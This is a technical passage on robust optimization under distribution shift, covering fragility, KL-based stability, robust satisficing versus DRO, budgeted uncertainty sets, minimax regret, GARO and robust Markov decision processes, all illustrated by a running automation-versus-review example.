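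Critics of info-gap theory complain that it evaluates options only near the estimate. Fragility has the opposite weakness, because a very distant possibility can determine it. In the example, a q of 1, where every case is unfamiliar, determines the fragility of both options. Suppose an upgrade halves automation's loss on unfamiliar cases to 5. Automation then loses less than partial review at every q below 0.8. But with a target of 1.6, its fragility is 3.58 and partial review's is 3.37, so the model still selects partial review. If the designer rules out any q above 0.5, automation's fragility falls to 2.0 and partial review's to 2.7, so the model selects automation. The designer therefore doesn't have to choose a radius, but still has to decide which distributions are possible.

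Long, Sim and Zhou suggest setting the target at a chosen percentage above the lowest average loss achievable on the training data. This lets the designer easily limit how much extra average loss to accept for robustness, because the chosen decision's average loss on those data can't exceed the target. But the percentage doesn't depend on how large a shift might be. In the running example the lowest average loss is 0.5, so the model keeps automation until the target reaches 1, which is 100% higher.

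### Measuring the shift that a system can tolerate

A designer can also use a target to assess a system that already exists. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, define a system's stability as the smallest KL divergence that raises its expected loss to the target:

$$I_\tau=\min_Q\big\{\mathrm{KL}(Q,\hat P) : E_Q[\text{loss}]\ge\tau\big\}$$

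This is info-gap robustness with KL balls as the sets. The closest distribution that causes failure is an exponential tilt of the nominal one:

$$Q^*(z)=\frac{\hat P(z)\,e^{\lambda\,\text{loss}(z)}}{E_{\hat P}[e^{\lambda\,\text{loss}}]},\qquad I_\tau=\max_{\lambda}\big\{\lambda\tau-\log E_{\hat P}[e^{\lambda\,\text{loss}}]\big\}$$

Cases with higher losses gain more weight, and λ is just large enough to bring the average loss up to τ. The second formula reduces the calculation to a search over one number.

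At a target loss of 1.6, automation fails when q reaches 0.16, at a divergence of 0.083. The tilt that produces this q has λ = 0.129 and multiplies the odds of an unfamiliar case by about 3.6. Partial review fails when q reaches 0.20, at a divergence of 0.140. Full review has no stability at this target because it already loses 2 per case.

The measure also has a probabilistic meaning. If m cases come from the nominal distribution, the probability that their average loss reaches τ by chance falls roughly like e^(−mI). This probability assumes unchanged conditions, so it doesn't measure how likely a shift is.

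Stability becomes harder to estimate as the threshold rises, because the estimate depends more heavily on losses that rarely appear in the data. Namkoong and colleagues study losses whose upper tail shrinks roughly like e^(−σt), where a larger σ means extreme losses are rarer. As the threshold increases, λ approaches σ. Once λ exceeds σ/2, the quantity the designer must average, e^(λ·loss), has infinite variance, and a few of the largest losses dominate the estimate.

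For exponentially distributed losses, this happens when the threshold exceeds twice the mean. At lower thresholds, the error shrinks like n^(−1/2), so reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as much data. At four times the mean, it shrinks only like n^(−1/4), apart from logarithmic factors, and the same reduction takes about 10,000 times as much data. There is a proof that no other estimator can achieve a better rate across the class of distributions studied. If the designer doesn't know σ, the error may shrink no faster than 1/log n, so going from a thousand observations to a million would only halve it.

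Rare cases are still a problem even though losses in the running example can't exceed 10. If q is 0.05, a sample of 20 cases has a 36% chance of containing no unfamiliar ones. With such a sample, automation would appear infinitely stable, because no reweighting could produce a loss above zero.

One test of the measure compared three ways of scheduling jobs on a server. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning had the lowest average cost in its training simulator, at 1,869. The average was 1,904 for a simple rule that weighs the cost of further delay against the speed of service, and 2,337 for serving jobs in order of arrival. With the threshold set at about twice the network's average cost, the simple rule had the highest stability, at 0.236, followed by the network at 0.225 and serving in order at 0.108. The small gap between the simple rule and the network widened at higher thresholds.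 The simple rule also performed better than the network in five simulated shifts, which included sudden surges in arrivals and gradual slowdowns in service.

The measure can only reweight losses that the data make possible. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, also allow the cases themselves to change. Their method penalizes moving a case and increasing its weight separately, then finds the combination with the smallest total penalty that raises the loss to the target. If the penalty for moving a case is infinite, the result is the stability measure of Namkoong and colleagues. The method covers corrupted inputs as well as changes in the mix of cases, but the designer has to set the two penalties, which brings back the problem of comparing different kinds of error.

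### Loss bounds for deployment

The constraint in robust satisficing limits how far a loss can exceed the target. Designers may also want to know how much worse a decision will be than the best one available in deployment. Li, Mao and colleagues, whose bounds for ERM and DRO appeared at the start, derive a similar one for robust satisficing:

$$\text{excess loss}\;\le\;k_\tau\,d(P_{\text{train}},P_{\text{deploy}})+\varepsilon+(J_{\text{train}}-J_{\text{deploy}})+\frac{C}{\sqrt n}$$

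Here k_τ is the fragility of the chosen decision, and ε is the gap between the target and the lowest average loss on the data. The three bounds differ in their first two terms, while the last two terms have the same form in all of them.

| Method | Term that depends on the shift | Penalty for robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | L × size of the shift | None |
| DRO | L × distance from the deployment distribution to the nearest member of the set | Worst-case rise in loss, within the radius, for the decision that is best in training |
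| Robust satisficing | k_τ × size of the shift | ε |

L is the fastest rate at which loss can change as a case changes, and Li, Xu and Zhan proved that fragility never exceeds L. DRO therefore shortens the distance that matters, while robust satisficing reduces the loss added per unit of distance. Raising the radius or the target reduces the term that depends on the shift but can increase the penalty. The 2024 paper's bound for satisficing also included a sampling error that shrank very slowly in high dimensions. The newer proof avoids this for bounded data.

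In a simple example, a decision x between 0 and 1 has loss |1 − xz|, every training case has z = 1, and every deployment case has z = a. ERM chooses x = 1, which gives a loss of 0 in training and |1 − a| in deployment. DRO also chooses x = 1 for every radius r below 1, because its worst-case loss, 1 − x + rx, is lowest there. Robust satisficing with a tolerance ε below 1 chooses x = 1 − ε.

| Value of a in deployment | Loss of ERM, and of DRO with r = 0.5 | Loss of robust satisficing with ε = 0.6 |
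|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 1 (no shift) | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 0.6 |

Satisficing does worse than ERM when a is between 0 and about 1.43, and better outside that range. The DRO bound doesn't improve on the ERM bound for any shift here. Its two terms add up to the larger of the radius and the size of the shift, while ERM's bound is the size of the shift. A positive radius can therefore shrink one term without changing the decision or lowering the total.

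### When the designer knows the size or the direction of a shift

A fair comparison has to give both methods the same information. Li, Mao and colleagues first suppose that the size of the shift is known but not its direction. They use this size as the radius for DRO. For robust satisficing, they set the target to the ERM decision's worst possible loss under a shift of that size.

The penalties of the two methods are then almost equal in large samples. DRO's other term is zero because its set contains the deployment distribution, while satisficing's other term is k_τ times the size of the shift. The bounds therefore favour DRO. A smaller bound on excess loss doesn't guarantee a smaller loss, so the researchers also ran simulations.

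They simulated a shop that orders two products before it knows demand. Demand for each product averages 50 in the training data. Each unsold unit costs 1, and each unit of unmet demand costs 3 for the first product and 5 for the second. The shop can order at most 105 units in total. As in the earlier stock-ordering example, an ordinary Wasserstein ball would leave the orders unchanged, so the researchers allowed only the two average demands to shift.

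Across 500 random directions for each size of shift, DRO generally had lower losses than satisficing. Satisficing did worse than ERM overall, and its disadvantage grew with the size of the shift. DRO also did worse than ERM in some directions. It moved stock towards the second product, where shortages cost more, and this increased losses when demand rose mainly for the first. It gained more when demand rose for the second.

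In the other case, the designer knows the direction of the shift and has to guess its size. DRO takes the guess as its radius. Satisficing takes the ERM decision's loss at the guessed distribution as its target. If the guess is too low, the DRO set doesn't reach the deployment distribution. Satisficing has the smaller shift term if

$$\frac{\text{guessed size}}{\text{true size}}\;\le\;1-\frac{k_\tau}{L}$$

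Robust satisficing's penalty is also no larger than DRO's, apart from sampling error, because its target depends only on the guessed distribution. DRO guards against every distribution at that distance, including ones in directions the designer has ruled out. If the guess is right or too high, DRO's shift term is zero, and the bounds don't show which method is better.

The same calibration works in the running example. Suppose q rises from 0.05 to 0.25 in deployment. ERM chooses automation and loses 2.5.

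| Guess for q | DRO radius | DRO choice and loss | Satisficing target | Satisficing choice and loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.03 | Full automation, 2.5 | 0.8 | Full automation, 2.5 |
| 0.12 | 0.07 | Full automation, 2.5 | 1.2 | Partial review, 1.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | Partial review, 1.8 | 2.5 | Full review, 2.0 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | Full review, 2.0 | 4.0 | Full review, 2.0 |

If the designer guesses 0.12, the expected rise is 0.07, which is 35% of the true rise. Fragility at the resulting target is 3.79 and L is 10, so the condition holds for ratios of guessed to true rise up to about 62%. The 35% ratio is within that limit, so satisficing does better. If the designer guesses 0.08, the expected rise is 15% of the true rise. The resulting target is too strict for partial review, so fragility is 9.68 and the condition holds only for ratios up to about 3%. The condition therefore fails,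 and both methods keep automation. If the guess is correct, DRO does better.

The shop simulation gave similar results when the known shift mainly raised demand for the second product, which both methods tend to protect. When the guess was far too low, both could beat ERM, and satisficing could beat DRO. When the guess was too high, DRO usually beat satisficing, although DRO's losses rose for very high guesses. When demand rose mainly for the first product, the extra stock was of the wrong product. DRO then performed about as well as ERM for low guesses and worse for very high ones, while satisficing got worse quickly as the guess increased.

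In the earlier simulation of ten shops, which could also transfer stock to one another, satisficing had lower total costs than DRO when the designer greatly underestimated the rise in demand. Its advance orders increased steadily with the designer's guess, so it could cost more than ERM when the guess was too high. DRO's orders depended much more on price. When advance orders cost 5 per unit, the overbuying described earlier made DRO cost more than both satisficing and ERM. At 20 per unit, DRO ordered more cautiously and could cost less than satisficing.

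The ranking also depends on whether the designer cares more about average or high costs. At the 95th percentile of total cost, satisficing did better than DRO at most guesses, even in some cases where DRO had a competitive average. The bounds concern only average losses, so they don't explain this result. All of these comparisons use the researchers' rule for converting a guessed shift into a target, which they acknowledge may not be the best one in practice. A designer whose target comes from a budget or contract wouldn't use this rule.

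### Is satisficing robust optimization in disguise?

Robust satisficing uses the same ingredients as DRO, which raises the question Sniedovich asked about info-gap theory. One conversion is simple. *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2023) notes that designers can rewrite classical robust problems as a search for the largest uncertainty set that still meets a target, which is what info-gap theory does. The model of Long, Sim and Zhou limits a rate instead, so its conversion is different.

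Wang, Ran and colleagues (2025), in *On the Equivalence and Performance of Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Satisficing*, work it out for the Wasserstein distance. Let k*(τ) be the lowest fragility that any decision achieves at target τ. Within a radius r, that decision's loss can't exceed τ + r k*(τ). DRO amounts to choosing the target that makes this limit as low as possible:

$$\min_x\max_{P\in\mathcal U_r}E_P[\text{loss}(x,Z)]=\min_\tau\big\{\tau+r\,k^*(\tau)\big\}$$

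Every DRO solution is also a robust satisficing solution, because robust satisficing gives the same decision when its target is the one that achieves the minimum in the DRO problem.

The reverse holds under a further condition. Wang and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex in the decision and any mixture of two permitted decisions is also permitted, then k* is a convex function of the target. For any target in the relevant range, the designer can then find a matching radius from the slope of that function:

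$$r=-\frac{1}{\text{slope of }k^*\text{ at }\tau}$$

When options can't be mixed, satisficing can select one that DRO doesn't select at any radius. Wang and colleagues give an example with three yes-or-no choices. The same thing happens in the running example if we add a stricter form of partial review that loses 1.35 + 3q on average. At a target of 1.5 its fragility is 3, compared with 3.47 for ordinary partial review, so satisficing selects it. DRO never selects it, because ordinary partial review has a lower worst-case loss if q can't exceed 0.55, and full review has a lower one if q can exceed 0.22.

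Now suppose the designer can also split cases at random between arrangements. Sending half to ordinary partial review and half to full review loses 1.4 + 2q on average. This mixture also loses 1.5 under nominal conditions, but its fragility is only 2, so satisficing selects it instead of the stricter review. DRO with a radius of 0.25 accepts the same mixture, because ordinary partial review, full review and every mixture of the two have a worst-case loss of 2 at that radius.

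However, many satisficing targets can correspond to a single DRO radius. Each target between 1 and 2 leads to a different mixture of partial and full review, but they all correspond to a radius of exactly 0.25. DRO picks partial review alone just below that radius and full review alone just above it. Similarly, in the one-point example, every satisficing decision between 0 and 1 corresponds to a radius of 1, where all decisions are equally good under DRO. A designer who tried radii of 0.9 and 1.1 would miss the decisions that satisficing recommends. The two methods can therefore share a family of solutions mathematically even if DRO hardly ever returns most of them in practice.

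*Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021) reports earlier findings that satisficing solutions dominate those of data-driven robust optimization, and that satisficing generally performs better when cross-validation chooses the target and the radius. But if convexity makes the two families of solutions identical, neither can contain a better decision than the other, so any advantage must come from which targets and radii the designer tries and how the designer chooses among them. Without convexity, satisficing can have a real advantage because its family may be larger.

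### Why the starting number still matters

The matching radius comes from solving the satisficing problem first, so it doesn't help a designer who has to choose a number in advance. *From Optimization to Satisficing* (Ma, Lu and Long, 2026) shows how much this can matter for a seller who doesn't know how much a buyer is willing to pay. The buyer's valuation lies between 0 and 1, and all values are equally likely under the nominal distribution. Under both methods, the best strategy is to draw the price at random, and the two price distributions have the same general shape.

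Ma and colleagues derive the exact condition for the two strategies to coincide. Because revenue is a gain and not a loss, the signs change, and the matching revenue target is

$$\text{target}=\text{worst-case revenue at radius }r\;+\;k\,r$$

With a radius of about 0.031, DRO guarantees an expected revenue of 0.20. Robust satisficing gives the same prices when its target is about 0.232. People often set the target to the guaranteed revenue of 0.20 instead, which leads to different prices. With the 0.20 target, a buyer who values the product at 0.25 has about a 31% chance of being able to buy it under satisficing, and no chance under DRO.

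For a nominal distribution like this one, every buyer does at least as well under satisficing with the lower target. In simulations, satisficing also earned the seller more than DRO when most buyers had low valuations or the radius was small, but less in other conditions.

The same mistake is possible in the running example. With a radius of 0.07, DRO picks automation and guarantees a loss of at most 1.2. But setting the satisficing target at 1.2 leads to partial review. To reproduce DRO's choice, the designer has to subtract the fragility times the radius (10 × 0.07 = 0.7) from 1.2 and set the target at 0.5. Info-gap theory doesn't need this correction, because it requires the loss to stay below the target throughout the set.

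A radius and a target that lead to the same arrangement can also lead to different ones after the system changes. Before the upgrade described above, a radius of 0.15 and a target of 1.6 both lead to partial review. After automation's loss on unfamiliar cases falls to 5, the same radius leads to automation, while the same target still leads to partial review. This happens even though the designer hasn't changed their opinion about how far q might rise and the organization can still accept the same loss.

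Performance therefore varies with how designers choose the parameters, as Wang and colleagues also found in their experiments. Designers can't learn the size of a future shift by cross-validating either a target or a radius.

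## Measuring and reducing over-conservatism

A designer who can't learn the size of a future shift from data may choose a very large uncertainty set to be safe. The resulting decision can be over-conservative, and there are two measurable signs of this. One is a high price of robustness, the extra loss under nominal conditions:

$$\text{price}(x)=E_{\hat P}[\text{loss}(x,Z)]-\min_{x'}E_{\hat P}[\text{loss}(x',Z)]$$

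In the running example, the price is 0.5 per case for partial review and 1.5 for full review, which loses 2 instead of 0.5.

The other sign is a guarantee too weak to be useful. If a project fails whenever its average loss exceeds 1.6, its manager gains little from a guarantee that full review loses at most 2.

A large increase in nominal loss doesn't by itself prove that a decision is too cautious. Gotoh and colleagues note that researchers usually judge DRO by expected loss alone, which makes it hard to defend against the charge of conservatism because nobody has measured the benefit gained in return for the extra loss. In the running example, a designer who raises Q, the largest q in the set, from just below 0.30 to 0.31 moves from partial to full review. This lowers the loss from 2.04 to 2.00 if q is 0.31, but raises it from 1.0 to 2.0 under nominal conditions. Few designers who saw both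 figures would accept that exchange.

Either the objective or the shape of the uncertainty set can cause over-conservatism. As Kuhn and colleagues explain, classical robust optimization treats every outcome in its set equally and optimizes only for the worst. Applied to single cases in the running example, it would always result in full review.

*On Data-Driven Robust Optimization With Multiple Uncertainty Subsets* (Li, Yorke-Smith and Keviczky, 2025) addresses the shape of the uncertainty set by joining several small sets instead of using one large one. Suppose unfamiliar cases may become more common (q up to 0.20) or harder (a loss of 20 per case under automation), but never both. A single box covering both changes also contains their combination, so automation's worst-case loss is 4. Using a separate set for each change excludes the combination and reduces the worst-case loss to 2.

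This remedy takes much more computation when a plan covers many steps. With K subsets at each of N steps, there are K^N combinations. A building's heating plan for 12 hours in half-hour steps has 24 steps, so even two subsets per step give almost 17 million combinations. Li and colleagues find the worst combination by solving one larger problem with yes-or-no variables, instead of a separate problem for each combination.

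### Limiting how much goes wrong at once

If every uncertain quantity has its own range, the worst case usually puts all of them at their worst values together. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a way to prevent this in *The Price of Robustness* (2004). They scale each of n errors to lie between −1 and 1, then limit their total size with a budget Γ:

$$\mathcal U_\Gamma=\Big\{z : |z_j|\le 1,\;\sum_{j=1}^n |z_j|\le\Gamma\Big\}$$

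A budget of zero allows no errors, and a budget of n allows every quantity to reach its worst value. For a loss that is linear in the errors, the calculated limit fails with a probability of at most

$$e^{-\Gamma^2/(2n)}$$

provided that the errors are independent and symmetric around zero.

The bound relies on errors cancelling out. In the simplest case, where all the errors affect the loss equally, the limit fails only if their sum exceeds Γ. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most e^(−θΓ) times the average of e^(θ·sum) for any positive θ, and that average is at most e^(nθ²/2). Setting θ to Γ/n gives the bound e^(−Γ²/(2n)).

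Suppose a firm uses one arrangement at 100 equally busy sites. It estimates q at 0.10 for each site, but the true value could be anywhere from 0 to 0.20. The table shows the worst-case average loss per case.

| Budget (sites at their worst) | Full automation | Partial review | Full review | Choice | Bound on probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 2.00 | Full automation | None |
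| 25 | 1.25 | 1.30 | 2.00 | Full automation | 4.4% |
| 40 | 1.40 | 1.36 | 2.00 | Partial review | 0.03% |
| 100 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 2.00 | Partial review | Cannot fail |

With a budget of 25, the firm can automate and promise an average loss of at most 1.25 with more than 95% probability. If it guarded against the worst case at every site, it would choose partial review, which loses 0.2 more per case than automating if the estimates are right.

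For n quantities, the budget needed for 95% protection is about 2.45√n, which is roughly a quarter of the quantities when n is 100 but only 2.5% when n is 10,000. With five quantities the formula gives more than five, so the budget is no less conservative than guarding against all of them.

*When Is Two-Stage Sample Robust Optimization Asymptotically Optimal?* (2026) describes budgeted sets as among the most popular in practice. They are popular partly because, for many problems of choosing a best combination, such as a shortest route, a computer can solve the budgeted version efficiently whenever it can solve the ordinary one. *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) notes that, after more than 20 years of research, it is still largely unknown how to build these sets from data in a principled way.

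Independence is the assumption most likely to fail under distribution shift. If a new kind of user arrives everywhere at once, q could rise to 0.20 at all 100 sites, and automation would lose 2.0 per case instead of the 1.25 calculated by assuming independence. A budget is therefore better suited to many separate local errors than to a single change that affects many sites at once.

### Comparing each option with the best one available

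Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951 as a less pessimistic alternative to the worst-case rule. It picks the option whose highest regret over the set is lowest:

$$\min_x\max_{P\in\mathcal U}\Big\{E_P[\text{loss}(x,Z)]-\min_{x'}E_P[\text{loss}(x',Z)]\Big\}$$

Suppose q could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5.

| Arrangement | Highest loss | Highest regret | Where regret is highest |
|---|---|---|---|
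| Full automation | 5.0 | 3.0 | q = 0.5 |
| Partial review | 2.8 | 0.8 | q = 0 and q = 0.5 |
| Full review | 2.0 | 2.0 | q = 0 |

The worst-case rule leads to full review, while minimax regret leads to partial review. Full review has high regret because, if no unfamiliar cases arrived, the designer could have automated and lost nothing.

Under minimax regret, the choice still depends on the size of the uncertainty set, but the set has to be larger than under the worst-case rule before the choice becomes cautious. If q can range from 0 to Q, the minimax regret choice switches from automation to partial review at a Q of 0.267 and to full review at 0.8. Under the worst-case rule, the same switches happen at 0.133 and 0.3.

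Like alpha-maxmin, minimax regret lets favourable conditions influence the choice, which can make it more optimistic than ignoring uncertainty altogether. Suppose the best estimate of q is 0.20, but q could be anywhere from 0 to 0.25. A designer who trusted the estimate would choose partial review, as would one who followed the worst-case rule. But partial review has a regret of 0.8 when q is 0, while automation's regret never exceeds 0.7, so a designer using minimax regret would choose automation. That designer accepts a loss of 2.0 instead of 1.6 if the estimate is right, and 2.5 instead of 1.8 in the worst case, to avoid missing a saving of 0.8 in the best case.

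### Letting the guarantee weaken gradually

An ordinary robust guarantee promises nothing outside its set, and enlarging the set often weakens the promise for likely conditions too. Globalized robust optimization, which Aharon Ben-Tal and colleagues developed, lets the limit rise with distance from the set. A simple version requires

$$E_P[\text{loss}(x,Z)]\;\le\;\tau+k\cdot d(P,\mathcal U)\qquad\text{for every possible }P$$

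where d(P, 𝒰) is the distance from P to the nearest member of the set. Robust satisficing has the same form, with the nominal distribution as the only member.

Suppose the designer wants a loss of at most 1.2 when q is 0.10 or less, and will accept up to 0.05 more for each percentage point above that. Automation meets the first requirement but breaks the second once q passes 0.14. Partial review meets both for every q, so the designer can promise a loss of at most 1.2 at a q of 0.10, 1.7 at 0.20 and 3.2 at 0.50. With an ordinary worst-case guarantee for q up to 0.50, the designer would have chosen full review, at twice the nominal loss.

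The designer now has to choose two numbers, k and the size of the inner set. This approach makes sense only if losses somewhat above the target are acceptable in unlikely conditions. If any loss above 2 would bankrupt the firm, a limit that rises to 3.2 would not protect it.

### Accurate predictions without useful error bounds

Choosing an uncertainty set is harder when the nominal estimate comes from machine learning, as it often does. Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, call a prediction "wild" if it is usually accurate but its proven error bound is very large. Neural networks and large foundation models often produce such predictions. A set based on the typical error is not proven to contain the truth, while a set based on the proven bound is so large that its guarantee is almost uninformative.

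In one example, a firm is deciding where to put a service hub. A customer's frustration is the square of their distance to the hub, so the best site is the customers' average location. The firm has only a predicted distribution of customers, so it considers the distributions in a Wasserstein ball around that prediction.

The robust guarantee quickly becomes useless as the service area grows. Moving a small share s of customers a long distance D uses sD of the radius but adds roughly sD² to average frustration, so distant customers dominate the worst case even in a small ball. In an unlimited area, the worst-case loss is infinite for any positive radius.

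Minimax regret avoids the infinite loss, but it can protect no better than choosing the predicted average location. A site's regret under any distribution is the squared distance between the site and that distribution's average location, so the rule picks the centre of all the possible averages. In an unlimited area, that centre is the predicted average, so the rule adds no protection. In the bounded area that Kurtz and van Parys simulated, its site had a higher worst-case loss than the predicted average at every radius, and also did worse when the prediction was exactly right.

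Their remedy is to compare worst cases with worst cases. The adversarial regret of a decision x at radius r is

$$A(x,r)=\max_{P\in\mathcal U_r}E_P[\text{loss}(x,Z)]-\min_{x'}\max_{P\in\mathcal U_r}E_P[\text{loss}(x',Z)]$$

This is the difference between the worst-case loss of x and the lowest worst-case loss available to a designer who knew the right radius. Globalized adversarial regret optimization, or GARO, then keeps the difference small at every radius under consideration:

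$$\min_{x,\,\alpha\ge0}\;\alpha\quad\text{subject to}\quad A(x,r)\le\alpha\,\phi(r)\quad\text{for every }r$$

The function φ sets how much adversarial regret is acceptable as the prediction error grows. If φ is always 1, α is the highest adversarial regret across all radii.

In the running example, the estimate of q is 0.05. Suppose the designer doesn't know whether the set should stop there or extend to 0.50.

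| Largest q in the set | Lowest worst-case loss | Excess of full automation | Excess of partial review | Excess of full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.133 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.30 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0 |

GARO picks partial review, whose worst-case loss is always within 0.8 of the best achievable. The designer needs to check only the two ends of the range because each option's worst-case loss rises linearly with q.

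GARO also corrects the earlier mistake of minimax regret, because it doesn't count how well automation would do if q fell to zero. When the estimate is 0.20 and q can't exceed 0.25, partial review has the lowest worst-case loss at every radius, so its adversarial regret is always zero and GARO keeps it.

Designers can also measure the excess as a percentage by setting φ to the lowest worst-case loss at each radius, which can change which option they choose. If q can't exceed 0.38, partial review has the smaller absolute excess, at most 0.5. But at a q of 0.05 that is an excess of 100%, while automation's excess never passes 90%, so designers using percentages would choose automation. Designers no longer have to choose a single radius, but they must still choose a range of radii, a distance and a scale for the excess.

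The percentage version has a known guarantee in one statistical setting. Suppose the error margin depends on an unknown feature of the data, such as the share of corrupted records, and the loss is the estimation error. GARO then recovers a 1993 result by Oleg Lepskii. With high probability, its error is at most about twice the margin available to someone who knew that share. In other problems α may be large, which means no available option does well across the whole range. In the hub example with an unlimited area, no site keeps the absolute excess bounded, so Kurtz and van Parys let the permitted excess grow as a power of one plus the radius.

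### How the method performed

Kurtz and van Parys tested GARO on a purchasing problem with 50 items. The buyer has to meet a total requirement at the lowest cost, but the prices are uncertain. They simulated five versions of the problem and five sets of 5,000 price observations for each kind of data, using 80% of the observations for training and the rest for testing.

They first examined ordinary robust optimization, which achieved its best balance of average and worst-case cost with sets so small that they contained none of the training or test observations. The guaranteed cost limit therefore applied to none of the observed prices. Larger sets contained more observations but led to worse decisions. This resembles Guo's finding that a ball can support a useful loss limit without containing the true distribution.

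The result is less damaging if the buyer cares only about average cost. In 50 dimensions, individual price observations lie far from their average, but 4,000 training observations are enough to estimate that average precisely. A small set can easily contain the true average prices, and its cost limit would then hold on average even though the set contains none of the individual observations.

With bell-shaped price data, GARO generally balanced average and worst-case cost better than the other methods. Robust satisficing came close, but its results depended heavily on the target. Minimax regret, approximated with the training observations, returned the nominal solution for small sets and very expensive decisions for larger ones. GARO also gave tighter cost limits than robust optimization and robust satisficing for nearly all settings across the range of the test observations. Robust optimization's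 limits were slightly tighter only very close to the prediction, where there were no test observations.

In a second kind of data, prices varied little for items with high average prices and a lot for cheap items. GARO's worst-case costs were close to the lowest of any method. At its more permissive settings, its average cost was lower than the nominal solution's.

The results were more mixed when prices occasionally rose to extreme levels. The strictest version of GARO had nearly the lowest worst-case cost. More permissive versions matched the nominal solution's low average cost but had higher worst-case costs than most of the other methods. Robust optimization, satisficing and minimax regret had low costs in the very worst case but higher costs than the nominal solution at the 90th percentile. A designer can therefore spend a lot to protect against the single worst outcome and still do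 badly in most of the less extreme bad outcomes.

GARO took about 6 to 10 seconds per problem, while ordinary robust optimization took about a second or less. The researchers chose each method's settings based on worst-case performance in preliminary experiments. Training and test data came from the same simulated distributions, so the tests measure how GARO handles variable prices but not how it would handle a shift between training and deployment.

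### How caution compounds over time

Over-conservatism can grow when a system makes a sequence of decisions. Researchers model such problems as Markov decision processes, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. In a robust Markov decision process, those probabilities are uncertain. The usual simplification is rectangularity, as in Epstein and Schneider's theory. Each state, or each state and action, has its own set of possible probabilities, and the worst case can combine the worst probabilities from every set.

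Suppose the designer must choose one arrangement for a year. In a normal month q is 0.05, and in a bad month it is 0.40. If the designer guards against every month being bad, full review has the lowest worst-case loss, an average of 2.0 per case. But if each month independently had a 5% chance of being bad, the probability of twelve bad months would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, and the probability of more than three would be about 0.2%.

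| Bad months allowed | Full automation | Partial review | Full review | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4.00 | 2.40 | 2.00 | Full review |
| 3 | 1.38 | 1.35 | 2.00 | Partial review |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.23 | 2.00 | Full automation |

An uncertainty budget can be applied over time by limiting the number of bad months the system guards against. This makes the guarantee stronger and reduces the performance given up for it, but only if bad months are unlikely to cluster.

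Timing also determines whether the system can learn. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example in which one action leads to a good state and another to a bad one, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Suppose the agent chooses 100 times and loses 1 each time it reaches the bad state. If the actions never switch, it can choose at random once, see the result and choose correctly from then on, for a total expected loss of 0.5. If nature can switch the actions before every choice, past results are useless, so the agent can only keep choosing at random and its total expected loss is 50.

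In another of Grand-Clément's examples, nature can use this freedom to increase losses even though the agent has no choices. A system has two states and loses 1 whenever it changes state. Nature picks the probability of moving to each state, and that probability doesn't depend on the current state. If nature must keep the same probability forever, the system changes state at most half the time in the long run. If nature can choose again at every step, it can make the system change state and lose 1 every time.

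*Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) likewise warns that the control problem can differ depending on whether an unknown is fixed at the start or chosen again at each step. A designer should allow repeated changes when conditions can change that often, for instance because attackers adapt. If the unknown is fixed, allowing it to change at each step adds caution that the agent could have avoided by learning.

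Designers can reduce this caution by linking the sets so that nature's choice in one state restricts its choices in others. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives the example of a single distance budget for the whole system instead of one for each state. Such links make the worst case less extreme, but *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) notes that they also make the problem harder to solve.

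A computer can usually work backwards from later decisions to earlier ones when the uncertainty sets for different states are separate. If the sets are linked, the worst case in one state may rule out the worst case in another, so the computer has to consider the states together. Grand-Clément shows that even calculating the worst-case loss of a fixed plan can then be NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every instance efficiently. The best plan may also depend on everything the system has observed, not just its current state.

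Some linked sets avoid this difficulty. In one model, a few shared factors determine all the transition probabilities. The problem is easy to solve if the immediate loss doesn't depend on the next state, because the same factor values are then worst in every state. But this also means the links don't reduce the worst-case loss compared with separate sets that cover the same probabilities in each state. The model can still help if pooling data about the factors lets the designer start with smaller sets.

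### When conservatism is worth its price

A high price of robustness may be acceptable if the harm is irreversible. A firm that automates too early may cause harm it can't undo, whereas one that reviews too many cases can cut back the next month and lose only the cost of the extra reviews.

Suppose a system will handle 10,000 cases, and automating them might cause permanent damage that adds 10 million to the total loss. Under nominal conditions, full review adds 15,000. If review would prevent the damage, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of damage under automation exceeds 0.15%. To show with 95% confidence that the probability is lower, the designer would need about 2,000 comparable deployments without a failure. A decision that looks over-conservative in ordinary data may be reasonable because those data can't rule out rare, severe damage.

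Repeated exposure strengthens the case for caution. A 1% chance of permanent failure each year becomes a 39% chance over 50 years. A low average loss in the surviving years doesn't compensate for a failure that ends the project, unless the loss function includes everything lost afterwards. Minimax regret needs particular care because it treats a missed saving as equally bad as the same amount of recorded damage. If the designer leaves the permanent part of the damage out of the loss, the rule will recommend too little caution.

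The risk of irreversible harm isn't always a reason for more review. If the system sorts urgent medical cases, delays from full review could also cause deaths. The uncertainty set and the loss function then have to include harm from delay as well as from automation. The earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good are another reason not to assume that the most restrictive option is the safest.

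Designers can often lower the price of robustness by applying the largest uncertainty sets only to irreversible actions. Suppose 2% of cases involve such actions, and unfamiliar cases are as common among them as elsewhere. Reviewing these cases and automating the rest gives an average nominal loss of 0.53. The price of robustness then falls from 1.5 to 0.03 per case, provided the designer can identify the irreversible actions before the system takes them.

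## Tests on real distribution shifts and in language model training

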